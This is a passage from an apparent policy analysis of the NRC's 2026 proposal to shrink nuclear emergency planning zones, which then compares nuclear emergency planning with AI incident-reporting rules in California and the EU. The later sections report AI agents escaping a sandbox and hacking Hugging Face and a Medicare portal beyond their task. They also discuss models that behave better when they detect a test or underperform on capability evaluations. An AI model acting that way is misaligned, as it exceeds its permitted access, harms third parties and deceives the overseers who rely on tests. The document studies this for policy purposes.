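| After eight years of operation, drop the required programme reviews, except of links with state and local governments | Drops independent reviews of the whole programme at any age, and keeps a yearly review of those links |
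| Base exercises on the accidents a plant is most likely to have | Does not adopt this, but asks whether exercises could be less frequent |

NEI called the ten-mile zone "unnecessarily conservative" because it is based on a very old safety study and treats all large plants alike. NEI did not expect large plants to get zones as small as those for small reactors.

The request about exercises would have applied the frequency cut-off to emergency workers' training. NEI argued that exercises with a large, fast release teach the wrong lessons, because SOARCA, the NRC's modern accident study, had found such accidents extremely unlikely. NEI wanted roughly the first five hours of each scenario to follow the most likely accidents in the plant's PRA. Staff could practise rarer situations separately in tabletop exercises.

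NRC staff replied that one lesson of Fukushima was that those responsible had not drilled their staff on an unlikely scenario. The NRC had applied that lesson, and its staff asked whether NEI's idea would mean a return to the mentality before the accident. They also asked which accidents would be too improbable to practise. NEI agreed that there would have to be a cut-off but had not chosen one.

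Leaving severe accidents out of the full exercise saves time but cuts the practice responders need most, because they have no experience of such accidents to fall back on. NEI is right, though, that training time is limited, and responders who always rehearse a fast release may become too ready to evacuate.

### Two to ten miles

Under the proposal, a plant's zone would generally have a radius of about 2 to 10 miles and be no larger than needed for predetermined, prompt protective measures. Any plant could also ask for a case-by-case decision under the 2023 rule's tests, which might shrink the zone to the site boundary. An operating plant could keep its ten-mile zone without taking any action.

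A plant that wanted to shrink its zone would need a licence amendment, and the state, local and tribal authorities concerned would have to agree before it applied. This would give those authorities more power than they had in the 1980s, when Calvert Cliffs asked for a two-mile zone and Seabrook for one mile. Under such a rule, Massachusetts could probably have stopped Seabrook's request by refusing to agree.

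The condition covers only changes to existing zones. A new plant would have to coordinate with the same authorities and describe that contact in its application, but it would not need their consent. Applicants would also no longer submit the state and local emergency plans.

A two-mile circle has one twenty-fifth the area of a ten-mile circle. People living between the two boundaries would lose the alerting system, the evacuation time estimates and the evaluated exercises that the NRC requires inside a zone, unless their state chose to keep them. The plant's emergency plan would still have to describe suitable actions outside the zone.

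The NRC bases the new range on research since 1978, including SOARCA, four technical studies dated between 2013 and 2025, and a newer risk assessment that covers accidents in several units at once. The NRC concludes that the 1978 analysis was conservative. The 1978 calculations would not themselves support two miles, since they favoured prompt evacuation out to five miles. The case for a smaller zone therefore depends on the newer finding that releases would be smaller and start later. SOARCA assumed that people would evacuate, so it is weak evidence that they can do without an evacuation plan.

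### What the zone would be for

The 1978 task force tested the zone against both the Protective Action Guides and early deaths and injuries. The NRC now focuses mainly on early harm. It describes the zone as the area where people could receive doses high enough to make them ill soon afterwards and to raise their risk of cancer later. Where cancer is the only concern, it prefers that officials decide what to do during the accident, using the best information they have.

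The agency also explains that the 1 rem in the dose test is not a limit, so a plant's zone does not have to cover every offsite place where the dose could exceed it.

A rough calculation shows how much area this could leave out. If an accident would give someone two miles away 25 rem, and dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, the dose would be about 5 rem at six miles and 1 rem at seventeen. With a two-mile zone, officials would have to decide how to protect everyone beyond two miles as the accident unfolded, whereas with a ten-mile zone they would already have plans for the most exposed part of that area.

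The best argument for this approach is that evacuations can themselves cause deaths. The NRC cites its 2021 study of displacement, which it also used in its response to the McKenna petition. A prompt evacuation out to ten miles could do more harm than good if the release were small. Waiting for information avoids needless evacuations only if the information arrives.

The weak point in the NRC's case is its reliance on quick dose projections from the plant. The NRC cites a passage from the EPA's manual on the Protective Action Guides that allows officials to choose the area for protective action at the time of the accident if the plant can supply those projections. The same passage keeps areas designated in advance for the most severe accidents and for cases where the plant cannot supply projections. Both conditions applied at Fukushima Daiichi, which could not send its data after losing power.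 Under the 2023 rule, a plant with no offsite zone does not have to be able to project offsite doses.

The NRC also argues that a boundary drawn at 1 rem would be unreliable, because for doses below 25 rem the distance at which a calculated dose falls to a given value can vary by kilometres. This is a good reason not to treat a calculated boundary as exact, and an equally good reason to plan somewhat further out than the calculation suggests, or to use a round number, as the task force did. The problem is worst for zones of less than two miles, where the NRC acknowledges that the uncertainty could be larger than the zone itself.

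### Reactors below 300 megawatts

The two-mile floor would not apply to facilities authorised to produce less than 300 megawatts of heat, which could have a site-boundary zone without extensive analysis. The NRC bases this on calculations that assume deliberately pessimistic releases and suggest a very low risk of acute doses offsite, and on studies by national laboratories and others of small and advanced designs.

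Size alone does not justify the provision. By the rough scaling of power and distance used for earlier designs, a 300-megawatt reactor would give the same dose at two miles as a large plant gives at ten, if the same fraction of the core escaped. The provision therefore assumes that a smaller fraction would escape. That may be true of many new designs, but being under the power limit does not show it. Big Rock Point and La Crosse, both below 300 megawatts, had five-mile zones.

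The limit applies to heat output, so the BWRX-300 planned for Clinch River would not qualify. The 300 in its name refers to megawatts of electricity. One NuScale module produces 250 megawatts of heat, which is below the limit, but a standard plant of six produces 1,500. Such a plant would qualify only if the NRC applied the limit to each module rather than to the whole plant, as it did when it defined small modular reactors in 2023.

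The NRC has asked the public whether it should consider features other than power, such as fuel type, containment performance or the site. A test based on those features would reflect the actual hazard more closely but would require some of the analysis that the power limit is meant to avoid.

The agency also presents its distances as consistent with international practice. IAEA standards recommend a "precautionary action zone", where people act before any significant release. It extends 1.9 to 3.1 miles for reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat and 0.3 to 1.9 miles for those between 100 and 1,000. The two-mile floor fits the first range, but a zone that ended at the fence of a 200-megawatt reactor would fall short of the second if the fence was closer than 0.3 miles. The IAEA also calls for a larger surrounding zone, where officials prepare urgent action to reduce the risk of cancer. The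 single American zone has done both jobs, so comparing it with only the inner IAEA zone makes the proposal look closer to international practice than it is.

Experience with the 2023 rule is of little use in judging the proposal. The rule had been in force for about two and a half years when the NRC proposed to extend it, and the agency cites its staff's reviews of sizing methods, not the performance of any plant. Applicants do not have to settle their emergency plans until they seek permission to operate. When the NRC reviewed past preliminary plans submitted with construction permits and early site permits, it found that they were often just outlines with placeholders.

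### Sirens, exercises and changes to the plan

Most plants now alert the public with fixed sirens and, as a backup, have emergency workers travel set routes to warn people. The proposal would no longer require a designated backup where a state uses a system that sends warnings through several channels at once. The NRC gives the example of FEMA's national alerting system, which reaches mobile phones, radio, television and weather radios. Such a system would probably warn more people than sirens do, especially indoors. But the channels can back each other up only if they do not fail together, and a long power cut after an earthquake or storm could disable several of them.

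The proposal would drop the requirement that a new plant hold its first full emergency exercise within two years before it starts up. An exercise at an existing reactor could also count for a new one beside it if their plans were similar. The two-year interval between later exercises would stay for now, but the NRC is considering extending it to three or four years, with extra drills in between, and using more tabletop exercises when offsite authorities are not taking part. At some sites the cycle in which a plant must practise the full range of scenarios could grow from 8 years to 16.

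The agency points out that a longer cycle could make it harder for staff to show their skills, especially at plants with high turnover. It heard similar objections in 1996, when it moved from yearly exercises to one every two years, and decided that the change was acceptable. That experience gives some reassurance about lengthening the cycle again, but over 16 years many employees could leave without ever practising some kinds of accident.

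The proposal would also loosen the rules for changing an emergency plan. At present, an operator must check whether any change would make the plan less effective and, if so, get the NRC's approval. The operator would do this only for changes that affect staffing, emergency facilities, accident classification, notification, accident assessment or protective actions. These are the same six subjects that NEI's request covered. For other changes, including those to communications between organisations, medical care and training, the operator would only have to check that the plan still met the regulations.

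Otto reports that at the 2025 meeting, NRC staff asked whether this could cause them to miss a serious weakness. NEI answered that any change carries some chance of missing something, but that it did not think the risk would grow. The list gives priority to the functions that lead to a decision, but carrying out the decision depends on some of the others. At Futaba Hospital, for example, rescue teams that had no way to contact one another left patients behind.

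Other parts of the proposal would affect every plant:

- The fifty-mile ingestion zone would disappear. Plans would instead describe how to protect food and water.
- Plants would still estimate evacuation times after each census, but they would no longer track population changes in between.
- Applicants for a construction permit would not have to submit a preliminary emergency plan.

The NRC would keep its basic standard of "reasonable assurance" that people near a plant can and will be protected. Where a zone extends offsite, the agency would still consider FEMA's findings on the offsite plans.

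### Reactors closer to towns

The same rule would make it easier to build reactors near large populations. The NRC has long preferred thinly populated sites and would continue to do so, but it would allow a reactor in a more crowded area, even inside a densely populated centre of more than about 25,000 people, if an assessment showed that the benefits to society justified the risks. The NRC cites reusing the infrastructure of a retired fossil-fuel plant as an example of a benefit. The risks it mentions include a larger total radiation dose to the population and greater economic losses after an accident.

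Together, the two provisions could allow a reactor of less than 300 megawatts to be built in a town with no offsite radiological plan. About 860 people live within two miles of the Clinch River site. In a city with 5,000 people per square mile, about 63,000 would live within the same distance.

The size of the zone depends on the dose to a single reference person, not on how many people live nearby. The siting assessment would take that population into account, but the NRC has not yet written the guidance for it. If the guidance assumed a prompt evacuation, the estimated risk would be lower, even though nobody had planned the evacuation.

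The NRC's position is defensible if the dose estimates are right, because a reactor that cannot cause a harmful dose at its fence is no more dangerous in a city than in a remote area. Cities also have more hospitals, firefighters and buses. If the estimates are wrong, however, an accident in a city would affect many more people, and they would take longer to leave.

Another part of the siting proposal has a test that might suit the zone better than a power limit. A reactor would qualify for lighter site studies if its "unmitigated" release would give a dose of less than 25 rem at the edge of its exclusion area. The calculation allows for a single event, such as an earthquake, disabling all the reactor's safety controls, and it does not depend on estimates of how rare accidents are. The 25 rem threshold is too high to show that neighbours would need no protection, but the NRC could use the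 same calculation with a lower threshold.

The proposal would let developers build some parts of a plant before they have a construction permit, without having to outline an emergency plan at that stage. Residents might not learn whether they were in a zone until the reactor was nearly finished. Seabrook's owners had a similar problem, with a large plant they could not operate because they lacked an evacuation plan.

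### Responses to the proposal

The NRC published the proposal in the Federal Register on 16 July and accepted comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which had supported the rule for small reactors, asked for 30 more days because of the document's length and importance. According to McGuire's summary of its comments, the Alliance urged the agency to keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment and to make sure its overlapping proposals did not contradict one another.

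The attorneys general of eleven states asked the NRC to withdraw the rule. The group includes Illinois, which has 11 operating reactors, and Massachusetts, which once refused to do emergency planning for the Seabrook plant. They report in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) that the NRC had refused more than half a dozen requests for extra time and had issued four related proposals within two weeks.

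The attorneys general call risk-based emergency planning valuable, but they object that vague descriptions of "interaction with response organizations" could replace binding state and local plans. Those plans settle in advance matters such as who monitors radiation, how agencies communicate and how often they train. The attorneys general also expect that state and local taxpayers would have to pay costs that plant operators now help cover.

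The state attorneys general's objection is strongest for new plants, which would only need to describe their contacts with local agencies. It is weaker for existing plants. The attorneys general want affected governments to have authority to approve major changes, and the proposal already requires those governments to agree before a plant changes the size of its zone, though not before it switches to performance-based planning. The attorneys general also want public meetings and access to the data behind any request, which would help local officials decide whether to agree.

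They argue that "societal risk" and "societal benefit" are so poorly defined that the NRC could use them to justify placing reactors in communities that already carry heavy environmental burdens because those communities need the jobs. Clear guidance could limit this danger, but the NRC plans to develop it separately.

FEMA has favoured formal offsite planning in related disputes. It refused to endorse the small zones at Clinch River. It also supported keeping offsite preparedness at closed plants until operators had moved all spent fuel from pools to dry storage, in comments on an earlier NRC proposal. Under the 2026 proposal, FEMA would not review a new applicant's contacts with local agencies. The NRC says states could still ask FEMA for help regardless of a plant's zone size.

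The NRC held three public meetings in August and discussed emergency planning at the last, on the 6th. The public questions that Nuclear News describes from that meeting were about the length of licences and reviews. It also reports that performance-based planning would be optional for all applicants and licensees. Nieh had made the same point to reporters in July, saying that "the name of the game right now is optionality", according to POWER. The plant's owner would make the choice, though local governments could refuse a smaller zone at an existing plant. They would have no comparable say over a new plant's zone.

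## Whether AI incident response faces the same trade

Reactor developers argue that a plant very unlikely to have a serious accident needs less emergency planning. Companies that build advanced AI models could make the same argument. In AI, prevention means training a model to behave safely, adding safeguards such as filters and access limits, and testing the model before release. Response means detecting an incident, telling affected people outside the company, stopping the system and limiting the harm.

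AI researchers already borrow from nuclear safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces a 1996 scheme of defence in depth whose fifth and last level is offsite emergency response. Mengesha (2026) makes the closest comparison with emergency planning in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, arguing that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha recommends copying nuclear safety, pandemic planning and cybersecurity, where organisations agree in advance on who must notify whom. People working on AI policy seem to have barely noticed the dispute over shrinking nuclear planning zones.

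### What developers have asked for

There is no well-known case of a developer, legislator or lobby group asking for lighter incident-response duties on the grounds that AI models are safe. Someone may have done so in the lobbying over AI laws, but for now such pressure is only a prediction.

The most prominent recent request was for broader rules. In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California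 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

A company has good reason to support stricter rules just after a public failure, so this request is weak evidence of what developers will want after several years without one. The nuclear industry asked for smaller zones when it had new designs to sell and safety studies to cite.

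California's duties got lighter before they became law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 allows 15 days and has no shutdown requirement, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. The firm describes the change as a move towards transparency, which is a different reason from the one reactor developers give.

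### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows how AI incident response works now. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept its access.

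Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August or earlier to 10 September | At least 29 days |
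| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle stage of the delay. The first and longest stage was the time before OpenAI detected the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.

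The last stage was a delay within the government. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. By contrast, the operator of a large reactor has 15 minutes to notify state and local officials, who have practised their response.

The harm was slight, so the case is poor evidence about how anyone would handle a severe incident. But it shows that a developer could take nearly two months to learn what a more damaging agent had done.

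It also shows a limit of risk ratings. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a low rating for a public model would not have covered it. The Seabrook study had a similar gap because it did not closely examine accidents during shutdown and refuelling.

Governments have since moved towards heavier duties. Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. These included considering mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents and developing options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that quotes the government's release. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

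### A low rating from tests the model may recognise

A developer that rates a model's risk as low will usually rely on tests. Mengesha cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda showing that even sophisticated evaluations of what models can do fail to capture how risks develop in the real world, especially when conditions change quickly or someone tries to misuse the model. Test results are also harder to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. In an invented example, a new model breaks out of a deliberately weakened sandbox in 2 percent of scenarios, compared with 30 percent for its predecessor, but shows signs of suspecting a test.

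The drop from 30 to 2 percent would look like progress in prevention. How much of it carried over to real use would depend on whether the model behaved the same way when it did not detect a test. If it behaved better when it detected one, the measured rate would be too low, and running more of the same tests would not correct it. Reactor analysts do not have this problem, because a valve does not work better when it is being inspected, but they have too little operating experience.

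Neither figure would be an accident frequency. Tests measure behaviour in scenarios that testers designed, not how often such behaviour would lead to serious harm outside testing. But AI does have the advantage that experience accumulates quickly. By the rule used earlier for reactors, a developer would need about three billion runs without a breach to show with 95 percent confidence that breaches happen in fewer than one run in a billion. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, while the world's power reactors have together run for about 20,000 reactor-years.

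That experience is less useful than its quantity suggests. Someone has to recognise a breach in the records, and the Medicare breach went unrecorded for weeks. A developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has learned much about its rare failures. Copies of a model also share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they share any weakness, as identical valves can share a manufacturing fault.

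Even a very low rate can produce many incidents. If one run in ten million ended in a breach, a billion runs would produce about a hundred.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table compares the code with the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

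| | California | European Union code |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents to report | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
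| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Does a low risk estimate extend the deadline? | No | No |

Both sets of deadlines depend on what has happened, regardless of how safe the developer thought the model was. Both also use computing power partly to decide which models they cover, much as the 1980 rule used a reactor's heat output. Computing power is a cruder measure, because it tracks what a model can do less closely than heat output tracks the radioactive material in a core. But a developer cannot lower it by reporting good test results.

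A developer's own risk estimate can still matter in California. A developer must report that a model deceived it to get around controls only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company that has already concluded that a model is safe may be slower to see such an increase. This would resemble a frequency cut-off, because the earlier safety analysis would help determine which events count.

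The European code comes closer to the nuclear trade. A developer may classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. It then no longer has to:

- give independent evaluators free access to the model to help monitor it after release;
- update its risk report for the authorities every six months, if the model is as safe as a reference model for every risk it has identified;
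- publish a summary of that report.

The incident deadlines stay the same. But outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed, so relying on them less because a model is judged safe makes it less likely that anyone will detect an incident showing that the judgement was wrong. As a safeguard, the developer has to justify the classification to the EU's AI Office. But a model released before the code's publication can be a reference model without having gone through the code's full risk assessment, if it meets other conditions.

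Relaxing outside checks is sensible when a new model differs little from one that people have used for a year without trouble, because outsiders could spend the time on riskier models instead of repeating the same checks.

Nuclear operators must also report events that have harmed nobody. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites a utility that notified the NRC in 2024 after a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The paper proposes a similar regime for AI that includes near misses. In Europe, a developer may have to revise its risk report after a near miss, but the reporting deadlines apply only to serious incidents. Three of California's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm.

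The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified in California, because nobody was hurt. A five-day limit like Europe's for cybersecurity breaches, counted from 12 August, would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI sent its email.

### No distance and no FEMA

A planning zone is possible because dose falls with distance, so officials can tell in advance who is most exposed. The risk from an agent with internet access doesn't fall with distance in this way. The OpenAI agent moved from one Australian agency to another during a single task, and neither agency had any reason to expect it.

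The nearest substitute would be a measure of what a model can do and which systems it can reach. A model that cannot find software vulnerabilities, or that has no internet access, is like a reactor with a small core, because it could do less damage even if its safety training failed. Lighter duties for such a model would resemble the five-mile zones at Big Rock Point and La Crosse, while lighter duties for a highly capable model because it rarely misbehaves would be closer to NuScale's case.

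The European code already exempts developers from its security measures for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. However, capability is harder to establish than the size of a reactor core, because a model might detect that it is being evaluated and underperform, which the code includes in its definition of deception.

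No organisation checks whether outside responders are ready for an AI incident, as FEMA does for nuclear plants. California, New York and the European Union now require incident reports, but The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* objects that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to disasters. The state's law, SB 53, requires the office to review the reports and publish an annual summary, but not to prepare or rehearse a response.

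Researchers have suggested ways to fill the gap. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency protocols. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that companies share the accident scenarios they develop with governments for use in response plans and tabletop exercises. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would state in advance what they would do in specific scenarios. Like the 1978 task force's spectrum of accidents, the scenarios would let people plan without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

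The European code offers some advance warning by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that authorities could use these estimates to plan their response.

FEMA objected at Clinch River that officials could not scale up a response from plans that did not exist, and no such plans exist for AI now. Reactor developers have to ask the NRC to remove a layer of protection, and the request leaves a public record that people can dispute. An AI company would not have to ask. If officials came to believe that models were safe, they might never build the layer, and no petition or hearing would mark the decision. Mengesha gives an economic reason to expect this outcome: preparedness benefits everyone a little, but only a few organisations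 pay for it.

In 1997, Thompson left open whether more safety in one layer justifies less in another. The nuclear dispute is over how much of a working system to keep, but in AI people would first have to decide how large the response layer should be.

### What heavy duties would cost

Reactor developers are right that preparing for accidents that will not happen wastes money, and the same applies to AI. The chairs who led the drafting of the European code expected its obligations to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to limit the duties to models at the frontier. Their argument is based on what the models can do, so it does not require trusting a developer's safety training. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Its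 law requires an annual review of the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. Requests for lighter duties are likely to come up in such reviews.

Mengesha warns that false alarms erode the credibility of warnings and create pressure to relax the standards. Stopping a system can also do harm. If a hospital came to depend on a model for its records or staffing, an abrupt shutdown could endanger patients, much as the hurried evacuation did at Futaba. Somani and colleagues point out that AI is becoming part of essential services, so this problem will probably grow. It is at least as good a reason to plan ahead, including deciding who would need a substitute, as it is to shut systems down less often.

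Some duties cost much more than others. A California incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and say whether the company was using the model internally. Dropping that duty for a model with a low risk rating would save almost nothing. Exercises, monitoring staff and people on call around the clock cost far more, and would usually be a waste for a model with little capability or access.

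Any rule that tied duties to estimated risk would also need an estimate that outsiders could check. The NRC reviews a reactor applicant's accident analysis before deciding on a zone. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but according to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions. NuScale also withheld its earthquake threshold from the public, but the NRC staff saw it.
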